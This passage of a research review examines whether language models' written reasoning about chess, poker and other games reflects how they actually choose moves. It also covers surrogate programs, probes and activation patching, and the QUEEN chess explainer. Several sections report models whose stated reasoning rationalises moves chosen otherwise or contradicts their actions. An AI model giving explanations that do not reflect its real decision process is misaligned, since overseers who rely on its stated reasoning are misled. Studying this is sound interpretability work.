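After training on moves alone, R1-Distill-Llama-8B found the best move more than twice as often as before. Yet in nearly 70% of positions, it didn't play the move to which its own analysis gave the highest win rate, so its skill must have come from something other than those win rates.

Rewarding the analysis restored its agreement with the move without reducing accuracy, which makes the text much more useful to a reader. It is less clear whether the analysis now determines the move. A model can also reach near-perfect agreement by choosing a move first and then giving it the highest win rate. Qwen3-8B's win rates were still off by about 22 percentage points on average. To find out which comes first, researchers could edit the win rates halfway through an answer so that a different move has the highest one, and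 see whether the model switches to it.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that the split depends on what a model practises before reinforcement learning. They trained one version of a seven-billion-parameter model mainly to name the best move at once, and another mainly to write out the best line for both sides, four to six moves long (counting each player's turn separately) and ending with an evaluation. After reinforcement learning, both played reasonably well. On a scale from 0 for the worst legal move to 1 for the best, the first version's legal moves averaged 0.82 and the second's 0.75.

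The two versions' reasoning was very different. In one answer, the version trained on single moves discussed moving the king to f2 and making the rooks active, then played b2b3, which it had never mentioned. The reasoning of the version trained on whole lines mostly matched its moves. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the first version had learned to pick moves without words, so its text rationalised a choice already made, while the second had learned to follow how a position develops. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the reasoning for faithfulness. Its scores correlated at 0.68 and 0.43 with those of two of the researchers, so they are a rough measure, but the mismatch in the b2b3 example is clear without them.

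Some explanations don't depend on the board. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a model on 12,002 positions with written explanations. In 28 of 100 test positions, the trained model announced a checkmate that wasn't there. It justified these false checkmates in nearly the same words on unrelated boards, with a text similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.27 for explanations of real moves. Kshirsagar then taught the model to do part of its reasoning silently, as lists of numbers instead of words. Replacing those numbers with random noise or one fixed list didn't change how often the model played legal moves. This is one researcher's work on one model, which still played illegal moves 39% of the time, but it suggests that we shouldn't assume a model's real reasons are in its hidden reasoning just because they aren't in its text.

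### Poker players that don't follow their own rule

Poker is convenient for testing stated reasons because a player can decide whether to stay in by comparing two numbers. Equity is a hand's expected share of the pot, and pot odds are the minimum share that justifies paying to stay in. For example, paying 10 chips into a pot of 50 requires equity of at least 10/60, or 0.167.

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a "knowing–doing gap" between a model's reasoning and its actions. In the clearest example, Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, reasoned correctly that it held a weak hand and should fold, and then raised. GPT-4.1-mini rated how well each model's actions matched its reasoning, from 0 to 2, on 20 samples per model. Qwen2.5-3B scored 1.53 and 1.60 in two kinds of poker, and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 1.85 and 1.88. The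 gap therefore seems to be small in better models.

The gap between a model's stated reasoning and its moves may be smaller still when researchers measure it carefully. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Yufeng Wang, 2026) compared two ways of reading a model's conclusion. A program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" found contradictions in 26.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions. When the model had to state its decision on a separate line, the figure was 0.7%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 22.0% to 1.8%. The phrase search had often picked up an action that the model mentioned only in passing. Dai and colleagues used a language model as judge instead of a phrase search, so this doesn't refute their result, but it makes large gaps suspect.

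Wang found more problems one step earlier, between the models' reasoning and their conclusions. He had the models write down their equity, their pot odds, the rule and the decision. The rule was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call, which means matching the bet. In one hand, Haiku wrote down an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167, restated the rule correctly, and called, although the rule required a raise. It described the hand as having only "marginal strength".

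Of the 1,928 Haiku decisions that Wang analysed, 38% differed from the reference action, which was based on a simulated estimate of the hand's equity. Wang could trace 653 of these errors, and in 218 of them Haiku had reasonable numbers and the right rule but drew the wrong conclusion. All but one of the 218 erred toward caution, whereas an inability to compare two numbers would have produced errors in both directions. When Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically and leave out caveats, the share of decisions with this error fell from 13.9% to 6.8%, which suggests that caution was part of the cause. This kind of mistake made up only 8% of the traceable errors by DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason, compared with a third of Haiku's.

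Haiku raises less often than the written rule implies. A better account is that Haiku follows the rule unless the hand looks weak, and then holds back. The remark about marginal strength suggests this, but Wang established it by comparing hundreds of statements with the actions that followed.

### Does the written reasoning do any work?

Research on other tasks offers more direct tests of whether a model needs its written reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists the standard ones: ask for the answer without any reasoning, insert a mistake, rephrase the reasoning, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same despite a mistake or filler, the model probably didn't rely on what it wrote. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested each written step in the reasoning of 16 models from leading developers. In most general-purpose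 models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. In o4-mini, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks. But a separate reasoning mode didn't always make a model rely more on its written reasoning. Grok-4 relied on it less in that mode than without it when judging sentiment.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews similar work and reports that reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models in one comparison, which used only one kind of misleading hint. It also reports that unfaithful reasoning is frequent in ordinary use. These findings fit the results from games. Whether a model's stated reasons can be trusted depends on the model, its training and the task, so a good result for o4-mini on arithmetic doesn't show that its explanations of chess moves are faithful.

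The evidence from games on the stronger models of 2026 concerns how well they play when they reason more. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generates new two-player card games, so that no model can have memorised a solution, and reports more than 40,000 matches among twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In further experiments, models with larger reasoning budgets won more in all four model families tested, though the gain was statistically significant in only one. Models also tended to win more when their reasoning dealt with what the game demanded, such as hidden cards or planning several steps ahead. They won about 0.7 chips more per game when the prompt described a computer opponent's strategy, so they can turn a written strategy into better moves.

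This makes it likely that reasoning helps these models play, but it doesn't test whether the reasons they give determined their moves. Longer reasoning also doesn't always accompany better answers. When Kim and colleagues trained a smaller model on chess with rewards for the move alone, its answers were correct 86% of the time when the reasoning ran to 256–512 tokens, but only 27% when it exceeded 1,024. The long answers may have come from confusion or from harder positions.

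### Changing the reason that the model gave

A more demanding test uses the explanation to predict what the model will do next. *Position* (2026) describes the general method. Researchers find a factor the reasoning treats as decisive, change it in the prompt, and check whether the new answer matches what the reasoning implies.

In chess, the paired test from earlier sections can use the model's stated reason as its hypothesis. Suppose a model sacrifices its queen and explains that the black pawn on h6 leaves the king exposed. If the explanation is right, the model should keep its queen when the pawn is back on h7 and everything else is unchanged. If it still sacrifices the queen, the pawn's position was not the reason, or at least not a necessary one.

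A changed move is harder to interpret, because a model that reacts to almost any alteration will seem to confirm whatever reason it gave. Parfenova moved a king or a pawn in 25 puzzles, without regard to the explanations, and Mistral-7B chose a different move in 96% of the altered positions. Some of those changes were probably right, since the alteration could spoil the original solution. To check for this reactivity, each test needs a second altered position, in which researchers change something irrelevant to the stated reason and the model should repeat its move. They also need to run every position several times, because a model that samples its answers may choose differently even when the board hasn't changed.

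## Inferring a language model's strategy from its behaviour and activations

Researchers can also ignore what a language model writes about its moves and study it like any other agent. They can fit a surrogate to its choices, or look for concepts in its activations and then edit them. In 2026 one group fitted surrogates to language models playing rock-paper-scissors, and another examined the activations of small models that had learned tic-tac-toe. Both games are far simpler than chess, so the results are easier to check.

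### Programs that predict rock-paper-scissors

In a single round of rock-paper-scissors, no strategy does better than choosing at random. Over hundreds of rounds against an opponent with habits, a player can win by working out the habits. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used this to compare people with language models. (This is a different group from the one that attacked KataGo.)

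Each game lasted 300 rounds, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The opponent was one of 15 bots. Seven followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats their own last move. The other eight counted patterns in the player's moves and played whatever would beat the move they predicted. The human games came from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices. Wang and colleagues had each of four language models play 20 games against every bot, for 90,000 choices per model.

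Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did, mainly because they found patterns in the bots' play sooner. GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model, won less often as the games went on.

To find out what lay behind these differences, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model improves programs step by step:

1. Start with a program that gives each move a probability of one third.
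2. Show Gemini 2.5 Flash this program, its score and a few earlier programs, and ask for a change that would improve it.
3. Fit the new program's adjustable numbers, ten at most, to the recorded games.
4. Score the program on how well it predicts moves and on how simple it is.
5. Repeat with the better programs.

The measure of fit is the normalised likelihood, which is roughly the probability that a program typically gives to the move the player actually chose. The measure of simplicity comes from software engineering and is called Halstead effort:

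effort = (a / 2) × (B / b) × (A + B) × log₂(a + b)

Here A is the number of operators in the code, such as plus signs, and B is the number of operands, such as variable names. The lowercase letters are the numbers of distinct operators and operands. The line "value = value + rate × error" has three operators, all distinct, and four operands, three of them distinct. Its effort is 1.5 × 4/3 × 7 × log₂ 6, or about 36. Longer programs with more kinds of symbol have higher effort scores, although a short program can still be hard to understand.

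Many programs fitted almost equally well, so Wang and colleagues kept those that no other program beat on both measures, then chose the simplest one whose fit was within 0.005 of the best.

They compared AlphaEvolve's best-fitting programs with three baselines. The first is random play, which scores 1/3 by definition. The second is a standard learning model from behavioural economics, extended to learn separately for every combination of both players' last two moves. The third is a recurrent neural network, which can fit almost any pattern but is hard to interpret. AlphaEvolve's programs beat the economic model for people and for all four language models. They did about as well as the neural network for people and GPT OSS 120B, and better for the other three language models.

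Wang and colleagues show most of these scores only in a chart, but they do report that the simple program chosen for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491. That is well above the 0.333 expected from guessing, but much of the model's play remains unpredicted. When they multiplied the payoffs by ten, which doesn't change the best way to play, the score fell to 0.462, a loss of about 18% of the program's advantage over guessing.

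### The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro

This program has two memories. One holds 27 values, one for each possible next move after each combination of the two players' last moves. The other holds nine numbers, which record how often the opponent has followed each move with each other move. After every round the program does the following:

1. It shrinks all 27 values slightly, so that old results count for less.
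2. It moves the value of the move just played towards the reward it earned, at one speed after a win and another after a tie or loss.
3. It also adjusts the values of the two moves that the player didn't choose, using what they would have earned.
4. It updates its record of what the opponent plays after each move.
5. It predicts the opponent's next move and works out what each reply would earn on average.
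6. It adds these expected earnings to the stored values, with small bonuses for habits such as repeating the last move, and turns the totals into probabilities.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors bot plays the move that beats its own last move 90% of the time, and each of the other two moves 5% of the time. After playing rock, the bot probably plays paper next, so scissors earns 3 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.05 = 2.65 points on average. A player who only counts how often the bot plays each move will find that each comes up a third of the time, and would expect every reply to earn the same 0.67 points on average.

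Wang and colleagues found this difference between the programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and for people:

| Player | Stored values of moves | Numbers that describe the opponent | Learns from moves not chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | 3 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 9 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 9 | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 27 | Yes |
| GPT OSS 120B | 3 | 3 | Yes |

They conclude that the three stronger models win more because they keep a more detailed picture of the opponent.

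### Does the program describe the cause?

Wang and colleagues warn that their programs "may not correspond to actual causal mechanisms of behavior" and treat them as hypotheses that predict well. Several features of the programs are reasons to take this warning seriously.

The programs for the three stronger models predict one another's games almost as well as their own. The gap was 0 on Gemini 2.5 Pro's games, 0.005 on Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 0.017 on GPT-5.1's. The data therefore provide little evidence about whether Gemini 2.5 Pro tracks nine numbers or 27.

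The human program is also less limited than the table suggests. It updates its three numbers by

new average = (1 − r) × old average + r × last move

where r is a learning rate fitted to the data. If r is close to 1, the average is just the opponent's last move. The program uses this average to look up its 27 values, so it could then learn a separate reply to each of the opponent's moves. How different the human program is from Gemini's depends on r as well as on the size of the memory.

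The larger record of the opponent may not explain the extra wins either. The stronger models outperformed people most against two bots that choose each move based on their own last move and whether it won. A record of what the opponent plays after each of its own moves can't capture such a rule, except during a run of identical results. The 27 stored values can capture it because they depend on both players' last moves. Gemini's advantage may therefore come from learning about the moves it didn't choose, which fills in those values faster. Refitting the program with one part removed at a time would help show which part matters.

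The comparison with people has two further problems. First, the language models received a written list of every earlier round before each choice, while people saw only the latest result and a tally, and had to remember the rest. A person with the same list might also notice patterns in the sequence of rounds. Second, one program had to describe the average behaviour of 411 people, most of whom played a single game. If they used different strategies, the average may look cruder than any one person's strategy.

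Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the programs, and its instructions asked for models of human behaviour even when the data came from language models. Most of the well-fitting programs for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro include stored values and a record of the opponent, perhaps partly because these features are common in the scientific literature that Gemini 2.5 Flash learned from.

This would be easy to test directly, because the language model receives the whole game as text and researchers can write any history they like. They could rearrange the opponent's early moves so that each move appears as often as before but follows different moves. If Gemini 2.5 Pro tracks which moves follow which, its next choice should change in the way its program predicts. If it only counts how often each move appears, its choice should stay the same.

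Strong play makes a model's strategy harder to infer from its behaviour. Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the card games in their tournament exactly, and GPT-6 Astra chose a move with no expected loss in 99.1% of the decisions they could score. A program that predicts such a player's moves may describe the solution to the game and contain nothing specific to the model. Mistakes are more informative about the player, as KataGo's errors with ring-shaped groups were.

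### Boards inside models that read only moves

A language model receives only text, so researchers looking for a strategy in its activations first need to know whether it represents the board. Early evidence came from small transformers trained on lists of moves. Othello-GPT, from 2022, learned to predict legal next moves in Othello without receiving the board or the rules. Probes could still recover the state of each square from its activations. When researchers edited the activations to flip a disc, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board.

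Simple linear probes did badly at first because they used the labels "black" and "white". They succeeded once researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "theirs", as seen by the player to move. To see why, let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Then

colour = m × t

which is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them. If the network stores the two separately, the probe will miss the colour even though the information is there.

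Researchers later found that they could read the board position, and an estimate of the players' strength, from the activations of a chess model trained on the move lists of online games. Training on moves can thus lead a network to represent the board, but not necessarily to learn a strategy, since a model like Othello-GPT only has to identify legal moves. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, add that Othello-GPT failed to generalise abstractions such as board symmetry. They asked whether a language model acquires such abstractions when training rewards it for choosing good moves.

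### Small language models learn tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a computer can find the best moves in all of them. Nagar and Tan trained three ordinary language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to play it by reinforcement learning. The models wrote some reasoning and then a move, and earned rewards for a legal move, the right answer format and, in one version of the training, the best move.

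The strongest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose the best move in 8.0% of positions before training and up to 75.6% afterwards. Its accuracy was nearly the same in positions it had not trained on, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers. It drew all 16 complete games it played against one of the smaller commercial models.

Nagar and Tan then studied the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They processed these with sparse autoencoders trained on general text, then mapped the results in two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps similar positions close together. They measured how clearly each board property separates the positions along the map's main axis using F, the variation between groups divided by the variation within them. They also trained probes on the unprocessed activations. A probe score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

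| Property | F before training | F after training | Probe before | Probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 2,330 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strategic situation, such as "must block" | 82 | 194 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Symmetry | 26 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The turn dominates the map before training, and the stage of the game dominates it afterwards. Both are easy to determine from the prompt. The strategic situation, which includes most positions where a player can win with a fork, shows up only weakly in the map throughout. Nagar and Tan conclude that training makes the model rely more on information already in the prompt and adds no new strategic concepts.

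The probe scores are better evidence for this than the map. Nagar and Tan also replaced t-SNE with a simpler measure, the share of variation along the activations' main direction. The figure for the turn again fell on this measure, from 15% to 6%, but the figure for the stage of the game stayed near 20%, so its large rise in the table may be partly an effect of t-SNE. The F values are also hard to compare between rows, because a low F means something different for 765 groups of symmetrical boards than for two possible turns.

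### Rotated boards and drawn boards

Behaviour gives clearer evidence on symmetry. Rotating a tic-tac-toe board rotates the best move with it. Nagar and Tan gave Qwen2.5-1.5B pairs of boards that were rotations or reflections of each other, and it chose matching moves in only 56.7% of pairs. The figure was 57.7% for boards it had never trained on in any rotation or reflection.

Some of these mismatches are ordinary mistakes. When a position has a single best move, a perfect player would choose matching moves on both boards even if it knew nothing about symmetry. In one version of the experiment, the model found the best move in about 62% of such positions. If it solved the two boards in each pair independently, it would get both right about 39% of the time, but its moves matched in 60.5% of pairs. This may mean that it uses symmetry a little, or that some positions are easy in either orientation.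 The result shows that the model doesn't apply symmetry reliably, but it may still have learned something about it. Leela Zero, which isn't a language model, also treats rotated boards differently.

Changing how the prompt presents the board had a larger effect. The usual prompt describes each row in words. Nagar and Tan report that the best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when they drew the board in text characters instead. Their detailed results show somewhat smaller drops of about a third, from 75.6% to 50.3% for the strongest version and from 71.6% to 47.4% for another. Replacing X and O with random symbols lowered the strongest version's accuracy only to 70.1%.

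The drawing contains the same information as the description, so a model that first converted either one into the same internal board would play equally well from both. Qwen2.5-1.5B evidently relies on the wording to some extent. The activations support this, because before training the clear separation by turn is absent when the board is drawn. Still, the untrained model found the best move on only 12.2% of drawn boards, so what it learned in training is useful in both formats.

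### Changing the activations

Nagar and Tan used activation patching to find where the model settles on a move. They built 100 pairs of boards. The two boards in each pair differed only in the position of one enemy piece, which gave each board a different single best move. They ran the model on one board and, at the point where it gives its answer, replaced one layer's activations with those from the other board.

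Without a patch, the model mistakenly played the other board's best move in 10 of 100 cases. With a patch at layer 25 of 28, it played that move in 66. Patches at layers 13, 17 and 21 made no difference. In another experiment, pushing the activations along the direction that separates X's turn from O's never made the model switch to playing for the other side.

Nagar and Tan infer that the choice forms in the late layers and that the model doesn't compute its move from the prominent features in the middle layers. The layer 25 result is good evidence that the activations there affect the move. The failures in earlier layers are weaker evidence, because the patch covered only the place where the answer appears. The model can still get information about the original board from the words that describe it, which may undo an early patch. A test comparable to the square-by-square patching of Leela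 would patch the words for the piece that moved.

In one control, a patch from an unrelated board carried over that board's move in only 12 of 100 cases. This is also puzzling, because if the activations at layer 25 already held a finished answer, such a patch should work about as easily as the others. Perhaps the last three layers still combine the patched activations with the text of the original board.

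The study also does not explain how the model finds good moves in unfamiliar positions if it has learned so little strategy. The model may recognise threats while it writes its reasoning, after the point where Nagar and Tan recorded its activations. They acknowledge this possibility and note that their tests cover only the properties they chose.

Their largest model has 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the results may not hold for larger models. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, gave models from the same family a written description of the rules and strategies before six text games, including tic-tac-toe and poker. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with the description in every game, while the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters mostly did better. Each win rate comes from only 20 games, so any single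 difference could easily be due to chance, but the small model's decline in all six games is less likely to be. If larger models can use a strategic idea that only distracts a small one, they may also represent such ideas more clearly. Tic-tac-toe involves too little strategy to test this well.

### Why these methods are harder to use on language models

AlphaZero's chess network only evaluates chess positions, so any pattern in its activations relates to chess, whereas a language model uses the same layers for every subject. Many of the features that Nagar and Tan found respond to words in the prompt such as "Row 1" and "empty", and it is hard to distinguish reading the prompt from playing the game. This difficulty is mainly a limitation of present tools. Researchers can restrict the inputs to one game, and patching works even when they can't name the features involved.

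A more basic difficulty is that a model may play each game differently, so a strategy extracted from one game would not help to predict its play in another. There is some evidence against this. Shadarevian and colleagues used results from 50 card games to predict how models would rank on ten new ones, and the predicted rankings had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual ones. The correlation was 0.95 for six further games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. Models therefore seem to have some general strategic ability, although equally strong models can play quite differently.

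Language models also make a choice over many generated tokens, while Leela's network chooses a move in one pass. Patching each of the 64 squares in each of Leela's 15 layers takes 960 runs. Patching every token in every layer of a 28-layer language model takes 14,000 runs for one 500-token answer. The amount of computation is a practical problem that faster methods could reduce.

Randomness in a model's choice of words is closer to a fundamental problem, because an explanation may have to cover many possible texts for one position. But this may matter less for strong models, since Shadarevian and colleagues found that the strongest one almost always gave the same answer to the same prompt. Surrogates avoid the issue, as when Wang and colleagues predicted moves without using any of the reasoning that came before them.

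A language model's play can depend on how the prompt is worded, so a strategy extracted from it may apply only to the prompt that the researchers used. AlphaZero doesn't have this problem because it always receives the board in the same form. A language model could in principle avoid it by learning to turn every description of a position into the same internal board. When Shadarevian and colleagues corrected errors in their rule texts and game software and reran matches, no model moved by more than one place in the ranking. This is mild evidence that strong models cope with changes in wording, though many individual moves could change without affecting the ranking. Researchers can reduce the problem by fitting a surrogate to games played under several wordings and testing it on a new wording.

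Outsiders can record the moves of Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.1, but they can't probe or patch their activations, because the companies that made these models chose not to release the weights. In the tournament by Shadarevian and colleagues, the seven highest-ranked models were all closed, and the best one with public weights, Gemma 4 31B, came eighth. Developers can run such experiments on their own models, and anyone with enough computing power can run them on open ones. GPT OSS 120B would be a good first choice, because Wang and colleagues have already written a program that predicts its play. Researchers could look in the model's activations for the three numbers that the program uses to describe the opponent, change them, and see whether the model's next move changes as the program predicts.

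## Joining a chess network to a language model that explains its moves

Chess networks play very well, and much better than language models, but they don't produce the fluent explanations that language models do. Several groups have tried to combine the two into one system that finds a strong move and explains it in words. Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen of Princeton University present the latest attempt, QUEEN, in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*.

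They also measured how well leading language models play unaided. Each model played 32 games against chess engines of known strength. On the rating scale of the chess site Lichess, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201, GPT-5.6 Sol 2071 and GPT-5.6 Luna 1822. The median grandmaster has a blitz rating of 2730 there, so Gemini's expected score against such a player is less than 5%.

### Giving a language model the engine's findings

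One way to combine the two is to put what the engine has found into the language model's prompt. Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, did this with concept vectors. (They are not the Kim and colleagues who trained models on written chess analyses.) For each of Stockfish 8's hand-written terms, such as king safety, they took the 5% of positions with the highest scores and the 5% with the lowest. A linear probe on a Leela network's activations, trained to separate the two groups, gave the vector **v**. To comment on a move, their program computes

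change in concept = **v** · **z**(after the move) − **v** · **z**(before the move)

where **z** holds the activations, and tells GPT-4o which concepts changed most.

Five players rated comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o alone scored 0.36 for correctness, 0.43 with the engine's evaluation and 0.60 with both the evaluation and the concepts. Comments people posted online scored 0.62. Adding the concepts reduced the share of comments with tactical errors from 40% to 26%, but errors about long-term advantages stayed about as common (26% and 28%). That is surprising, since a concept like king safety should help most with long-term advantages.

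This method needs someone to supply the move. It picks the concepts that the move changes, which may not be the ones that led the engine to choose it. For example, capturing a pawn changes the material balance even when the point of the capture is to open a file.

Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, trained a small language model, C1, to find the move itself. They used Stockfish to solve each training puzzle and prompted Gemini 3 Flash to turn the solution into a few sentences of reasoning, written as if it didn't know the answer and was discovering it step by step. C1 learned from about 39,000 of these texts, then from reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct move. It went from solving almost no puzzles to solving 48.1% of a 900-puzzle test. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.8%, and GPT-5, the best model in the comparison,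 solved 76.7%.

The pretence raised C1's accuracy from 16.3% to 20.1% in a smaller trial with 8,000 texts. But it also makes the texts a poor record of how the move was found, because Stockfish found it by search and Gemini made up more human reasoning for it. C1, however, writes its reasoning before its move, so that reasoning can affect its choice. Tang and colleagues suspect that the reasoning misses the real logic of harder puzzles, because reinforcement learning raised accuracy on beginner puzzles from 51% to 65% but lowered it on expert puzzles from 26% to 22%. With only 100 puzzles at each level, the drop could be due to chance.

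### What is lost in putting an engine's knowledge into words

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, tested whether a player can follow an engine's strategy from a description. They had a language model describe a small tree of moves from a puzzle, made up of Stockfish's best moves and up to three opponent replies at each turn. Another language model, given the description, then played the puzzle. They also tried opponent replies outside the expected line and continued with the one that the player handled worst.

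Players usually did better with a description than without one, but worse than with the tree itself as structured text. The names of relevant concepts, such as "fork", hardly helped on their own. Cui and colleagues conclude that putting a strategy into words is "beneficial but lossy".

In *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this loss by passing some of Leela's activations directly to a 14-billion-parameter language model. They built two versions. In the first, the language model queries Leela about a position and receives a text listing Leela's top moves with their probabilities and values. In the second, called LLAMIA, it also receives 32 lists of numbers computed from Leela's activations, which it processes as if they were words. They call the difference in performance between the two versions "verbalization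 debt".

| Task | Text only | LLAMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the moves of human players | 45% | 53% |
| Rank puzzles by difficulty (correlation) | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Rank puzzles by how interesting people find them (correlation) | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Comment on whole games (a language model's rating, 0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Some of LLAMIA's scores differ between the study's tables (such as 0.67 and 0.71 for difficulty), but most of the gaps here are much larger. The content of the 32 lists also matters. When Harini S I and colleagues trained a version with eight of the lists taken from other positions, the correlation for interesting puzzles fell from 0.52 to 0.38.

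At least part of the loss comes from summarising too briefly, and a longer text might avoid it. Harini S I and colleagues say the result on interesting puzzles was poor because the text leaves out how Leela distributes probability over all the legal moves, but a program could print those probabilities. The tree that Cui and colleagues used was also text, and it helped players more than prose did.

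### The parts of QUEEN

QUEEN also reads Leela's activations directly. It joins a Leela network of 240 million parameters, from the family in which researchers found look-ahead, to SmolLM3, a general language model with three billion parameters and little chess training. Sixteen connections carry information from successive layers of Leela to every second layer of most of the language model. Each one computes

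**h** ← **h** + tanh(α) · attention(**h**, **e**)

where **h** holds the language model's activations for one token and **e** holds Leela's activations for the 64 squares. The attention step, called cross-attention because it links two networks, determines how much to take from each square. The number α starts at zero, so the connections have no effect at first and gain influence gradually during training.

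The language model then has to learn to read what comes across this bridge. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the bridge on questions that a program can generate and answer, while both networks stayed frozen. The questions came in four stages, each with its own accuracy on unseen questions:

1. The present board, such as which pieces stand on the g-file (99.97%).
2. The moves available now, such as which pieces can give check (98.97%).
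3. The board after one to eight further moves, such as which pieces stand on the fourth rank once a bishop has gone to h4 (99.97%).
4. The moves and threats on that later board, such as which pieces attack or defend d5 once a pawn has gone to e4 (96.07%).

To show the model what an explanation looks like, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse 15,000 positions. Each analysis included prose, a best move, an expected line, other promising moves and an evaluation. The researchers removed analyses that recommended illegal or bad moves and trained the model on the remaining 8,602. This first version had a rating of 1782.

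Leela's activations and the questions were both essential. The first version chose an acceptable move in 73.9% of tactical puzzles. This fell to 9.7% when the researchers replaced Leela's activations with a written list of the pieces, and to 1.3% when they kept Leela but left out the questions. Both altered versions were rated 514, the same as C1, which lost all 32 of its games. This is strong evidence that QUEEN's moves depend on Leela's activations, but it doesn't show whether or how much the prose contributes.

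### One position through the training loop

Like AlphaZero, QUEEN trains on the results of its own search, but with explanations in place of move probabilities. The underlying rule, a simple form of the Bellman update, is

value of a position = the highest value of −(opponent's value after the move), over the candidate moves

In one of the study's sample positions, it is White's 13th move and QUEEN considers Qc2, a3 and e4. Its finished analysis puts White ahead by 0.54 pawns after Qc2, level after a3 and behind by 0.32 after e4. If the loop started from this position and arrived at the same evaluations, it would go as follows:

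1. The current version of the model explains the position and names the three candidate moves. If Stockfish rates all three as poor, its own best move replaces the worst of them.
2. The model explains each of the three resulting positions separately, from Black's side. Black's evaluations are −0.54 after Qc2, 0 after a3 and +0.32 after e4.
3. Stockfish checks the reply that each explanation recommends. Suppose that the reply to e4 is a mistake, meaning that it lowers the expected winning chance by ten percentage points or more. The program then abandons the original position and starts again from the one after e4, since the model has to understand that position first.
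4. If all three replies are sound, the program selects the move with the lowest value for Black, which is Qc2.
5. A second language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three explanations into one for the original position. Its instructions forbid it to add chess ideas of its own, and require it to recommend Qc2 even if the prose makes another move sound better.
6. The program finds the first move at which the new expected line differs from the model's original one. If the original began with e4 and Stockfish prefers Qc2, the new explanation joins the training set.

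The model then trains on 150,000 to 285,000 of these merged explanations, so it learns to write one from the position alone. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the loop seven times.

In the training data, each move is chosen by comparing numbers, and Qwen then writes prose to fit it. Stockfish checks the moves and expected lines, but no step checks whether what the prose calls a fork really is one. The researchers acknowledge that false statements of this kind can pass from one round to the next.

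### Better moves than explanations

QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346 and 2539, dropped to 2434, then rose to 2559 and 2697. Each rating comes from four games against each of eight engines. The standard error at QUEEN's level would be about 80 points if every game had a winner, and somewhat smaller with draws. The drop from 2539 to 2434 may well be due to chance, but QUEEN's 496-point lead over Gemini is far too large for that. With this much error, QUEEN could be noticeably stronger or weaker than the median grandmaster. It is still weaker than Leela, and Bhaskar and colleagues regard this gap as a form of verbalization debt.

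They tested the expected lines on 1,000 tactical puzzles and 1,000 ordinary positions, and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the prose from 1 to 5.

| Measure | QUEEN | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: first move is not a mistake | 91.6% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| Puzzles: no mistake in the whole line | 68.8% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ordinary positions: first move is not a mistake | 97.1% | 89.0% | 86.8% |
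| Ordinary positions: no mistake in the whole line | 66.6% | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Soundness of the moves discussed | 3.51 | 3.55 | 3.51 |
| Correct use of chess concepts | 2.76 | 3.30 | 3.61 |
| Fluency | 4.45 | 4.98 | 4.99 |

QUEEN leads clearly on first moves, but by only a few points over the whole line. When its first move in a puzzle was sound, the rest of the line was also sound 75% of the time, compared with 81% for Gemini and 79% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is a little unfair to QUEEN, because it probably finds the first move in some harder puzzles where the others fail. Even so, QUEEN often seems to pick the right move without working out the line that would justify it.

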